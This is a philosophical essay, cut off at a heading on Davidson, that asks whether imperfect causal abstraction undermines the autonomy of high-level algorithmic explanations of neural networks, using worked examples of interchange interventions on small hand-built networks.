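# Whether imperfect causal abstraction refutes the autonomy of high-level explanations of neural networks

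## How an algorithm can describe a neural network, and how the fit is scored

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A training procedure sets the weights, so the people who build a network can read every number inside it and still not understand how it solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how these networks work internally. Its researchers try to explain a network by finding a short algorithm that it carries out.

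A proposed algorithm can match a network's behaviour while misdescribing its workings. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when an algorithm gets both right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for the whole field, partly to guard against just-so stories unconnected to what happens inside the network. The theory defines a strict relation, though, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that perfect scores are rare in complex networks.

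Many philosophers hold that biology, psychology and economics can explain things in their own terms, without help from physics, and they call this independence autonomy. An algorithm proposed for a neural network looks like the same sort of explanation. But if the algorithm gives the wrong result in some cases, and only the details of the weights can correct those errors, then whether it has any autonomy is open to doubt. The dispute depends on what "fit" means, which the theory defines precisely.

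### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small logic circuit for a task from comparative psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs exhibit the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it requires comparing relations, not just objects. Humans and chimpanzees pass it, but other primates and pigeons so far have not.

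The circuit has four input variables, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1, meaning "same relation", if B1 equals B2, and 0 if they differ. Running the model means filling in the inputs and then applying the mechanisms in order. On the input (0, 1, 0, 1), both pairs mismatch, so B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1.

An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the mechanism with a constant. For example, holding B2 at 1 while the input stays at (0, 1, 0, 1) makes C drop to 0, although A3 and A4 still differ. Supplying an input is also an intervention, because it overrides the default values of the input variables. Interventions can reveal structure that ordinary runs don't. A lookup table with sixteen rows would give the same output as the circuit on every input, but it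 has no intermediate step corresponding to B2 that could be held fixed.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its units are the variables, and the weighted sums are the mechanisms. Described this way, the network is the low-level model. The high-level model is the circuit or other simpler causal model that a researcher proposes as an explanation.

### Alignment and exact abstraction

Comparing two models with different variables requires a translation between them, which Geiger and colleagues call an alignment. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a map from the group's values to the high-level variable's values. The groups do not overlap, and low-level variables with no counterpart go into a leftover group, which the high-level model ignores. The maps can be partial, meaning that some states of a group may have no corresponding high-level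 value.

An alignment yields two functions. One, written τ, translates complete states of the low-level model L into complete states of the high-level model H. The other, written ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Exact abstraction holds when, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the low-level model after the intervention i, and Run gives the full list of values that a model takes when it runs. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention into its high-level counterpart, applying that to the algorithm, and running the algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) similarly describes the condition as agreement between intervening and then abstracting, and abstracting and then intervening.

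Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the underlying notion as "exact transformation" in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Their definition, like later versions, also requires ω to preserve order, so that if one intervention adds to another at the low level, it must also add to it or leave it unchanged at the high level. The idea is that two models can be consistent descriptions of one system at different levels of detail. If the equation holds, the models agree about what happens and about what would happen under any covered intervention, so a single mismatch means that the equation fails.

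### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a hand-built network that carries out the circuit. It has thirteen variables: four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output y. Every unit after the inputs applies the function max(0, n), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

The four units of the first hidden layer compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1), max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3). In each pair of units at most one is above zero, and the two add up to the size of the difference between the inputs. Write S1 = |x1 − x2| and S2 = |x3 − x4| for these gaps. The second hidden layer computes max(0, S1 − S2), max(0, S2 − S1), S1 and S2. The output unit adds the first two of these numbers, which gives |S1 − S2|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

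y = max(0, |S1 − S2| − 0.99(S1 + S2)).

An output of 0 stands for "same relation", and anything above 0 for "different relation".

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but the intended value is almost certainly −0.99. With +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 0 + 1.98 = 1.98, which stands for "different relation", when the right answer is "same". The network is also a simplified version of a larger one in the journal paper by Geiger and colleagues, and the formula printed there subtracts the corresponding terms.

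The alignment matches each input x1 to x4 with A1 to A4. It matches B1 with the first two hidden units and sets B1 to 1 when those units are equal, which on any real run means both are 0. It matches B2 with the other two units of that layer in the same way. C corresponds to y and is 1 when y is at most 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. Three operations turn the network into the circuit: dropping some units, merging others into one variable, and treating many values as one. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into these three operations.

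When the inputs are 0 or 1, each gap is 0 or 1 as well, which leaves four cases to check.

| S1 | S2 | Difference of the gaps | 0.99 × their sum | y | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same | same |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | same | same |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | different | different |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | different | different |

The table also covers interventions on the hidden units. On binary inputs, the two units behind B1 can only be in the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rest of the network depends only on their sum. If an intervention sets the units behind B1 and B2 to any reachable states, one of the four rows still applies, so the fit is exact. For example, if the input is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the first two hidden units are held at (0, 0), the network has S1 = 0 and S2 = 1, so y = 0.01, which translates to C = 0.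 Translating the input and intervention first means holding B1 at 1 in the circuit. B2 is 0, so C is again 0.

The restriction to reachable states matters. Suppose an experimenter forced both of the first two units to 5. They are equal, so a map that only checked for equality would translate this as "the first pair matches". But the next layer adds the two values and gets a gap of 10. If the second pair matches, y = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the network answers "different" where the circuit answers "same". No input produces the state (5, 5), because one of the two units is always 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard exclude such cases, since their kind of abstraction covers only interventions that stay within what the model actually does on its inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that arise from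 the model. The restriction is reasonable, but it means that an abstraction is exact only relative to a set of inputs.

### Where the fit breaks down

The published example uses only binary inputs, and the algorithm fits the network exactly. If we allow any real numbers as inputs, an extension that is not in the paper, the fit becomes imperfect even though the network's weights are unchanged. The algorithm can also stay the same, because B1 and B2 still test whether two numbers are equal.

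If both pairs match, both gaps are 0 and y = 0, as it should be. If exactly one pair matches, let s be the gap of the other pair; then y = s − 0.99s = 0.01s, which is above 0 for any gap however small, and the answer "different" is right. What remains is the case in which both pairs mismatch. The right answer is "same relation", so y ought to be 0. Let S1 be the larger gap. The quantity inside the maximum is

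S1 − S2 − 0.99(S1 + S2) = 0.01 × S1 − 1.99 × S2,

and it is above 0 exactly when S1 is more than 199 times S2. By symmetry the same holds with the gaps exchanged. The algorithm therefore gives the wrong result for the network in those cases and no others: both pairs differ, and one gap is more than 199 times the other.

The input (0, 200, 0, 1) is an exception. The gaps are 200 and 1, so y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network outputs "different relation". The circuit has B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, so it outputs "same relation". With (0, 199, 0, 1), the two terms cancel, and the network and circuit agree again. Only the ratio of the gaps matters, so inputs between 0 and 1 can also be exceptions, as when the gaps are 1 and 0.005.

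In an exceptional run, the alignment still assigns the right values to B1 and B2, because both pairs do differ. The error arises in the step from these variables to the output. The network's output depends on the size of the gaps, but the variables record only whether the gaps are zero.

Choosing a better number than 0.99 would not fix this. If the number is 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, the threshold becomes (2 − ε)/ε. An ε of 0.001 raises it from 199 to 1,999, but no positive ε removes it. If ε were 0, y would be 0 for every input, because the difference of the gaps can never exceed their sum, and the network would always give the same answer. The small margin that lets the network detect one matching pair also produces the exceptions.

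How much this matters depends on the inputs. If they are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the largest gap between two inputs is 199 and the smallest nonzero gap is 1, so the fit is exact. If 200 is also allowed, the fit is no longer exact. The larger network in the journal paper by Geiger and colleagues uses three shapes, each coded by two numbers. Based on the printed coordinates, the distances between the codes are all between about 1.3 and 1.6, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is far below 199. Their code confirms an exact fit for all 81 inputs, for the 81² interventions that fix one of the two intermediate variables, and for the 81³ that fix both.

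### Interchange interventions

Researchers can check every intervention by hand when there are thirteen variables, but not in a large trained network, so they use interchange interventions instead. An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the state of some part of it, then runs the network on the base while holding that part at the recorded state. Because the recorded state comes from an actual run, that part always takes a value it can reach. The experimenter then makes the same exchange in the high-level model to get a prediction, and compares it with the network's result.

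*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes and stores x + y, then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's stored sum with the source's changes that sum from 3 to 9 and the output from 6 to 12. If the network stores x + y in some group of units, then copying those units' values from the source run into the base run should also produce 12. If the network and the algorithm agree in this way on all pairs of inputs, for each intermediate variable, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The hypothesis includes where each variable is stored, so the method searches over candidate locations. There are also ways to learn the alignment between variables and units.

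The pair-comparing network can classify two inputs correctly but disagree with the circuit when values from one are copied into the run on the other. For example, the network correctly classifies the base (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source (0, 500, 0, 0), each of which has one matching pair. Copying the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run makes the gaps 500 and 1, so y = 499 − 495.99 = 3.01, which means "different relation". When B1 is copied from the circuit's run on the source into its run on the base, B1 and B2 are both 0, so the circuit outputs "same relation".

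In this network, the exchange produces the same state as the input (0, 500, 0, 1), because the two groups of units have no inputs in common. In networks whose units mix their inputs, an exchange can create a combination of states that no input produces, even though each state occurs on some input. Such a network can therefore fail the test even if it gives the right output for every input.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

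Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network to show this in their 2022 paper, which also defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. With one high-level variable and N possible inputs, there are N² ordered pairs of base and source inputs, and the accuracy is the number of pairs for which the two outputs match, divided by N². When there are too many pairs to test, researchers use a random sample.

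The network computes "and", meaning it outputs true only if both inputs are true. The algorithm copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, then outputs true if both are true. The network has two hidden units. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the first unit computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the two values, subtracts 1, and outputs true if the result is above 0.

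| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four outputs are correct. But suppose (false, true) is the base, (true, false) is the source, and V1 is exchanged. The algorithm then has V1 = true from the source and V2 = true from the base, so its output is true. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.50 from the base, which makes 0.95, and subtracts 1 to get −0.05, which counts as false. Each unit mostly tracks one input but also picks up a little of the other. On an ordinary run with two true inputs, these small contributions raise the total to 1.05, but an exchange can remove them and leave the total below 1.

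There are sixteen ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to exchange, which makes 32 interventions. Six of them give mismatched outputs, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%, even though the network never makes a mistake on an actual input. A single training step aimed at such mismatches raised the score to 100% without changing the network's behaviour on the four inputs.

The score of 81.25% depends on how a value of exactly 0 is read and on whether single tests or pairs of inputs are counted. In four of the six failures, the sum minus 1 is exactly 0, and they are failures only because the network's output is false at 0. If 0 counted as true, the outputs on the four ordinary inputs would not change, but the score would rise to 30/32, or 93.75%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the outputs match for every variable of the high-level model. The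 six failures fall on six different ordered pairs, so under that rule 10 of the 16 pairs succeed, and the network scores 62.5%.

Even so, the score has become the standard measure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, and it is one of several ways to make abstraction a matter of degree. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies these definitions to Llama, a large language model, to test whether an addition algorithm describes how it handles concepts that repeat in a cycle. Geiger and colleagues take a score of 100% over all pairs to mean that the algorithm explains how the network behaves. Below 100%, they think a higher score gives researchers more justification for reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network.

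That licence is limited because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out, the score uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention and ignores that model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Exact abstraction, as defined above, compares complete states instead.

The score also depends heavily on which inputs are used, even when the weights, the algorithm and the alignment stay the same. In the pair-comparing network, suppose each pair of numbers matches half the time and otherwise differs by a random gap, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An interchange fails only if both pairs are mismatched, which happens one time in four, and one gap is more than 199 times the other, which happens in one of every 199 such cases. So about one interchange in 796 fails, and the accuracy is roughly 99.87%. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the accuracy is 100%. If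 the first gap always lies between 200 and 300 and the second between 0 and 1 (but never at 0), every interchange fails and the accuracy is 0%.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* objects to relying on one global score for a related reason, which is that the score doesn't show which inputs the algorithm interprets well. It proposes looking for subsets of inputs within which the interchanges succeed. Such subsets are easy to describe for the pair-comparing network, because any collection of inputs works as long as no positive gap in one pair is more than 199 times any positive gap in the other. Nobody has a formula like that to start from when looking for subsets in a trained language model.

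## What it means for a high-level explanation to be autonomous

A mismatch between an algorithm and a network shows that the algorithm describes the network inaccurately in some way. The algorithm may still be autonomous, depending on what "autonomous" means. Philosophers use the word in several quite different senses, and in some of them the quality of the fit doesn't matter.

### Methodological independence

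In the mildest sense, a high-level explanation is autonomous if scientists can develop it without a more fundamental theory. Psychologists, for example, study implicit bias without a theory of quantum gravity. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, calls this methodological autonomy and treats it as something that needs explaining. The explanation may simply be that the equations of physics are too hard to solve for anything as large as a brain. In that case, psychologists' independence from physics would reflect human limits rather than anything about brains.

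Interpretability researchers have little of this independence, even when the fit is perfect. They test the algorithms they propose by copying internal states from one run of the network to another, which requires working with low-level detail.

### Irreducibility

The modern debate goes back to *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974), which argued that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics. Suppose economics has a law that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. Reducing this law, in the sense Fodor attacks, would require two physical kinds, P1 and P2, and a physical law that P1 events bring about P2 events. It would also require two bridge laws, one stating that an event is S1 exactly when it is P1, and the other that an event is S2 exactly when it is P2.

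Fodor's example is Gresham's law, which says that people hoard good money when bad money enters circulation. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, as the view Fodor calls token physicalism holds. But a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and he thinks it very unlikely that the list would be a natural kind of physics, meaning a category that appears in physical laws.

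Fodor argues that the list itself can't appear in a law, because joining laws with "or" doesn't produce new ones. He takes it to be a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat, but he doesn't think it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticizes the argument that the variety of physical forms blocks reduction, and maintains that one of its premises supports a form of reductionism.

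An alignment between a network and an algorithm looks a lot like the weaker kind of bridge that Fodor accepts. It matches a high-level value with a collection of low-level states that may have little else in common. In the pair-comparing network with binary inputs, B1 = 0 corresponds to the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the first two hidden units. It is hard to say whether that collection is a "natural kind" of the network, and we can't tell from an interchange score. So imperfect fit is not direct evidence for or against irreducibility.

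### Full independence

Fodor sometimes seems to claim more than irreducibility. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer 2009) distinguishes two readings of Fodor's position. On the modest reading, biology has its own concepts and evidence, but its laws hold because of physical facts and laws. On the ambitious reading, which Loewer thinks is Fodor's, it is a basic fact, not determined by anything in physics, that some generalization of biology or psychology is a law. Loewer grants that the ambitious reading is consistent with token physicalism. It conflicts only with a stronger physicalism, on which the facts about which laws there are also hold in virtue of physics.

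His main objection is that such laws would be redundant. If two worlds had the same physical facts and laws, but Gresham's law were a law in only one of them, people would still hoard good money in both, because the physics fixes what happens. It also fixes what people would have done in any other circumstances that physics allows, so economists in both worlds could make the same predictions and give equally good explanations. Loewer finds only a slight possible difference, about what would have happened under other laws of physics, and no experiment could test that.

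Nobody needs to claim this kind of independence for an algorithm. The weights, the alignment and the choice of interventions together determine whether the circuit is an abstraction of the network. A poor fit therefore doesn't take away full independence, because the algorithm wouldn't have it even if the fit were perfect.

### Objective explanatory superiority

Another claim is that high-level explanations are sometimes better than low-level ones, even for someone who knew all of physics and could do any calculation. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, discusses a version by Brad Weslake, who calls this view "autonomy". One of Weslake's examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law would hold in a world of Newtonian particles as well as in the actual quantum world, so it covers possibilities that a quantum explanation does not.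 Woodward isn't convinced, because the law would also hold in a world where little men moved the molecules in the right way, and he sees no reason why that should make it a better explanation of real gases.

Haug argues in *Abstraction and Explanatory Relevance; or, Why Do the Special Sciences Exist?* (2011) that some high-level explanations are objectively superior. Their superiority, he argues, depends neither on human cognitive limits nor solely on multiple realizability, which means that one high-level property can occur in many different physical forms.

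Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that interventionism, Woodward's theory of explanation, can deliver this superiority. On that theory, an explanation is better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. By this standard, a detailed low-level explanation would seem to be better every time. Interventionists had hoped to support high-level explanations by adding proportionality, the requirement that a cause be just specific enough for its effect. The standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red. When it pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being red seems to explain the peck better than its being scarlet.

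Franklin-Hall points out that whether proportionality favours red over scarlet depends on what one contrasts scarlet with. If the cause variable has the values "red" and "not red", one value goes with pecking and the other with not pecking. But this is also true if its values are "scarlet" and "cyan", so proportionality as Woodward had defined it doesn't favour either variable. One could require the variable to cover all the possibilities, which would favour red. But that would favour even more a kind of variable that scientists don't use in explanations, such as one that is true if the target is red, or the pigeon gets food, or someone tickles its chin, or an electrode stimulates its cerebellum.

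Woodward concedes that his earlier definition fails and proposes another. Among the explanations that researchers can actually produce, they should prefer the ones that represent more fully what the effect depends on. The scarlet–cyan explanation leaves out maroon and green. The lumped variable also falls short, because it hides that a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to colour but not to tickling.

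A low-level explanation that combines a variable for the exact shade with a list of the shades that make the pigeon peck captures everything the red explanation does, though less simply. On Woodward's criterion, then, red is no worse than the exact shade. This is weaker than the superiority Weslake wanted, but Woodward thinks it is enough, and his account of autonomy sets out when it holds.

### Conditional irrelevance

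Woodward's idea is that a high-level explanation is autonomous if, given the high-level facts, the remaining low-level detail makes no difference. The definition starts from relevance, which he understands in terms of interventions: one variable is relevant to another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Now take some high-level variables X, some low-level variables Y, and an outcome E. The low-level variables are irrelevant to E conditional on X if

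1. X is relevant to E;
2. Y is also relevant to E, when nobody holds X fixed;
3. once an intervention has fixed the value of X, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

In the pigeon's case, X is whether the target is red, Y is its exact shade, and E is whether the pigeon pecks. Changing the target from red to not red stops the pecking, so X is relevant. Changing it from scarlet to blue also stops the pecking, so Y is relevant too. But if X is held fixed, changing the shade makes no difference. The pigeon still pecks if the target changes from scarlet to maroon, and still doesn't peck if it changes from green to blue. The exact shade is therefore irrelevant given whether the target is red.

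The second condition limits the definition to cases where the lower-level detail has an effect. The phase of the moon makes no difference to the pigeon, whatever else is held fixed, but nobody would call the red explanation autonomous for that reason. The red explanation is autonomous because the shade does affect the pigeon, but only by making the target red or not red.

A badly chosen variable fails the third condition. Suppose X records only whether the target is scarlet. If an experimenter holds X at "not scarlet", the shade still matters, because the pigeon pecks at maroon but not at blue.

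Multiple realizability is much easier to satisfy than conditional irrelevance, because it only takes two different low-level states that share a high-level value. Conditional irrelevance requires that *all* the low-level variation within that value make no difference to the outcome. For a second pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, red is still multiply realizable because it comes in many shades, but knowing that the target is red no longer settles whether the pigeon will peck. Similarly, when the pair-comparing network accepts any real numbers, countless different gaps count as a mismatch, but the size of the gap can still change the answer.

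Whether the condition holds also depends on which outcome is being explained. Suppose the inputs to that network are whole numbers from 0 to 199. The circuit then fits exactly, and the values of B1 and B2 determine whether the answer is "same" or "different". But they don't determine y, the number the output unit produces. When only one pair matches, y is 0.01 if the numbers in the other pair differ by 1, and 1 if they differ by 100. The low-level detail is therefore relevant to y but not to the answer. Anyone who claims that an explanation is autonomous has to say which outcome it explains.

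Woodward connects autonomy with what researchers can do in practice. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that if lower-level details were not irrelevant in this way, one would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. He also distinguishes having an explanation from knowing that one exists in principle. For example, Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave.

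Neural networks are different in this respect because anyone who has the weights can calculate what the network will do after any intervention. The full low-level account is therefore available, even if no one can take it in, and researchers can't defend a high-level explanation by saying it is the only one they can produce. The case for autonomy has to rely more heavily on conditional irrelevance, which is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on how much anyone can calculate.

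### Autonomy in terms of probabilities

Robertson generalizes Woodward's idea, using probabilities in place of interventions. Let A be an outcome, such as the water in a kettle boiling. Let B be a high-level fact, such as the water being at 100°C, and let b be a particular low-level fact that makes B true, such as the exact motion of all the molecules. The outcome A is autonomous from b given B if two conditions hold:

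P(A | b) > P(A), and

P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

The first means that boiling is more likely given the molecules' exact motion than it would otherwise be. The second means that the exact motion doesn't change the probability of boiling once the temperature is known. In such a case, statisticians say that B screens off b from A.

Because b makes B true, "B and b" holds exactly when b does, so the second condition reduces to P(A | b) = P(A | B). Every molecular motion that yields a temperature of 100°C has to give boiling the same probability. That probability need not be 1, so the definition allows probabilistic high-level laws. But in a network with fixed weights, if b is the complete state of the relevant units, it gives every answer a probability of 0 or 1, and the high-level fact has to do the same. Robertson also accepts approximate equality, which makes autonomy a matter of degree.

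On this definition, autonomy is a relation between an outcome, a low-level fact and a high-level fact. The question of whether an algorithm is autonomous is therefore incomplete unless we also specify the outcome and the low-level fact.

A test based on probabilities can give a different result from one based on interventions. Suppose the pair-comparing network receives data in which a gap above 100 in one pair occurs only when the other pair matches, and all other nonzero gaps are between 1 and 100. The network never makes a mistake on such data. If the probabilities are frequencies over ordinary runs, B1 and B2 screen off the sizes of the gaps from its output. But an exchange can put a gap of 500 next to a gap of 1, and then the network no longer matches the circuit. Woodward says explicitly that he means relevance under interventions rather than statistical dependence, and causal abstraction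 also concerns interventions, so his version is the better guide here.

### Why reduction is no threat

Fodor treats autonomy and reduction as incompatible, but Robertson doesn't. Physicists can derive facts about temperature from facts about molecules, and the temperature still screens off the particular motions. A successful reduction may even show which details matter. Autonomy doesn't require a reduction either. Robertson is confident that facts about wildebeest migration are autonomous from quantum physics, although no one has derived them from it.

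Franklin similarly argues in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences* (2022) that autonomy can have a low-level explanation and still be real. For example, nerve signals are autonomous from the motions of individual ions across the cell membrane because of the membrane's gated ion channels.

The same is true of the pair-comparing network. The arithmetic for binary inputs shows how the weights implement the circuit and why the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interchangeable. A researcher who works this out has both derived the circuit from the weights and confirmed its autonomy.

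### From exact abstraction to autonomy

Robertson's example from statistical mechanics comes close to the definition of exact abstraction. A full probability distribution describes the particles of a gas, and a coarse-grained one leaves out certain correlations between them. To find the coarse-grained distribution at a later time, a physicist can let the full distribution evolve and then discard those correlations, or discard them first and let the coarse-grained distribution evolve by its own law. If both methods give the same result, the discarded correlations were irrelevant given the coarse-grained starting point. Exact abstraction likewise requires two methods to give the same result, with interventions in place of the passage of time.

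The link to Woodward's condition takes only a few steps. This is an inference from the two definitions, not a result that Woodward or Robertson states. Suppose that a high-level model H is an exact abstraction of a network L, and take two low-level interventions i and j with the same high-level translation, so that ω(i) = ω(j). Then

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j)).

The outer equalities hold because the abstraction is exact, and the middle one holds because the two translations are the same. So the interventions have the same high-level result, and any low-level difference between them is irrelevant to it.

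In the circuit, C depends only on B1 and B2, so exactness also implies something a little stronger. If nobody has intervened on the output in either run, any two runs of the network that agree on the translated values of B1 and B2 must also agree on C, whether those values came from an ordinary input or from an intervention. This is Woodward's third condition, restricted to the interventions that the alignment covers.

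Exact abstraction doesn't guarantee Woodward's other two conditions. A circuit whose output never changed could be an exact abstraction of a network whose output never changed, but neither the circuit's variables nor the network's would be relevant to the output. The pair-comparing network meets both conditions, because switching B1 from 1 to 0 can change the answer, and so can changing the first two hidden units from (0, 0) to (1, 0). With binary inputs, its circuit is therefore autonomous in Woodward's sense.

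### Splits and wrong rules

The derivation doesn't work in reverse. Conditional irrelevance can still hold when an abstraction is inexact, because an abstraction can be inexact in two ways.

One case is a split, in which low-level states lead to different results even though they have the same values for the high-level variables that affect the outcome.

The network with real-valued inputs has splits. It answers "same" to (0, 1, 0, 1) and "different" to (0, 200, 0, 1), although B1 and B2 are 0 for both inputs. No rule that uses only B1 and B2 can predict both answers, so conditional irrelevance fails. Robertson's version of the pigeon also has a split, because it pecks at red targets unless the light has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres.

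The other kind of failure is a wrong rule, where all the low-level states that share a description lead to the same result but the high-level model predicts a different one. With binary inputs again, a researcher might propose a slightly different circuit, in which C is 1 only if both pairs match. If both pairs mismatch, this circuit predicts "different". The two hidden units behind B1 can then be in the state (1, 0) or (0, 1), and so can the two behind B2, but the network answers "same" in all four combinations. The rule is wrong about two mismatches, but the low-level detail is still irrelevant. Changing one entry in the rule for C repairs the model, and the researcher can state the new rule without looking at the weights.

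Only a split therefore threatens autonomy in Woodward's sense, because predicting the result in a split case requires information that the high-level variables leave out.

It can be hard to tell the two apart, as the small "and" network shows. In all six of that network's failed exchanges, V1 and V2 are both true and the output is false. That looks like a wrong rule. But V1 and V2 can both be true in four different low-level states:

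| First unit | Second unit | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false |

The top row is the ordinary run on two true inputs, and the other rows come from exchanges. A rule that maps two true values to "true" fails in three rows, and a rule that maps them to "false" fails on the ordinary input. One can detect this split only by comparing the exchanges with the ordinary run.

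In this network, the result of the high-level intervention "make V1 and V2 both true" depends on how the experimenter carries it out. Woodward, following Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, calls such interventions ambiguous. In his pigeon example, the instruction is to show a pigeon a target that isn't scarlet, and the pigeon pecks if the experimenter picks maroon but not if the experimenter picks blue.

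Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't distinguish failures caused by splits from failures caused by wrong rules. With the mistaken circuit on binary inputs, an exchange fails whenever it leaves both B1 and B2 at 0. This happens for 64 of the 256 ordered pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 75%. There are no splits, so the circuit's variables screen off the low-level detail despite the low score. The correct circuit scores about 99.87% on random gaps, but its few failures all belong to splits, so its variables don't fully screen off that detail.

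Even a score of 0% needn't involve a split. The correct circuit gets that score on inputs where both pairs always mismatch and the network always answers "different". The circuit still isn't autonomous on these inputs, because B1 and B2 never change and so aren't relevant to anything, which violates Woodward's first condition.

To look for splits in a trained network, researchers would have to compare its runs with one another as well as with the algorithm's predictions. They could take many runs in which the algorithm's variables have the same values, some ordinary and some with exchanges, and check whether the outputs agree. A single disagreement proves a split under the alignment they are using, but agreement is weaker evidence against one, since an untested run might still differ.

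## The argument that needing low-level corrections destroys autonomy

If two runs of a network agree on every high-level variable and still end differently, nobody can predict both results from the algorithm alone. A critic can turn this into an argument that the algorithm isn't an autonomous explanation:

1. A high-level explanation is autonomous only if it accounts for the outcomes in its domain without citing low-level detail.
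2. An imperfect abstraction gets some of those outcomes wrong.
3. The high-level vocabulary has no terms for what makes the difference in those cases.
4. So a full account of the domain must cite low-level detail.
5. So the high-level explanation is not autonomous.

This argument is a reconstruction. No philosopher seems to have put it in exactly this form, but its parts have clear sources. Step 1 is a strict version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, applied to a whole domain at once. Step 2 follows from the definition of exact abstraction. Step 3 draws on Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970), which argues that some generalizations become precise only when restated in a different vocabulary. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) reaches a conclusion close to step 4 about neural networks in particular.

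The argument needs step 3 to rule out the possibility that a researcher could fix the explanation's errors without looking at the weights. Steps 1 and 2 may look sufficient, since an explanation that gets an outcome wrong hasn't accounted for it. But without step 3, any error in a rule would count against autonomy, even one with such an easy fix.

### The argument applied to the pair-comparing network

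The pair-comparing network supports step 3 well when its inputs are real-valued. It gives different answers to (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 200, 0, 1) although both pairs are mismatched in each input, so no combination of "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" can distinguish them.

The circuit's output depends only on B1 and B2, so a rule that used the gaps would belong to a different model, even though the gaps can be calculated from the numerical input variables A1 to A4.

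The inputs don't help with interchange interventions anyway. In the earlier exchange on the base input (0, 0, 0, 1), the first two hidden units came from a run on (0, 500, 0, 0), and the network's output was "different". If the experimenter copies them from a run on (0, 1, 0, 0) instead, both gaps are 1 and the output is "same". After either exchange, A1 to A4 are still 0, 0, 0 and 1, and B1 and B2 are both 0, so every variable in the circuit except the output has the same value. The only relevant difference is that one hidden unit holds 500 after the first exchange and 1 after the second.

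### Davidson on changing vocabulary

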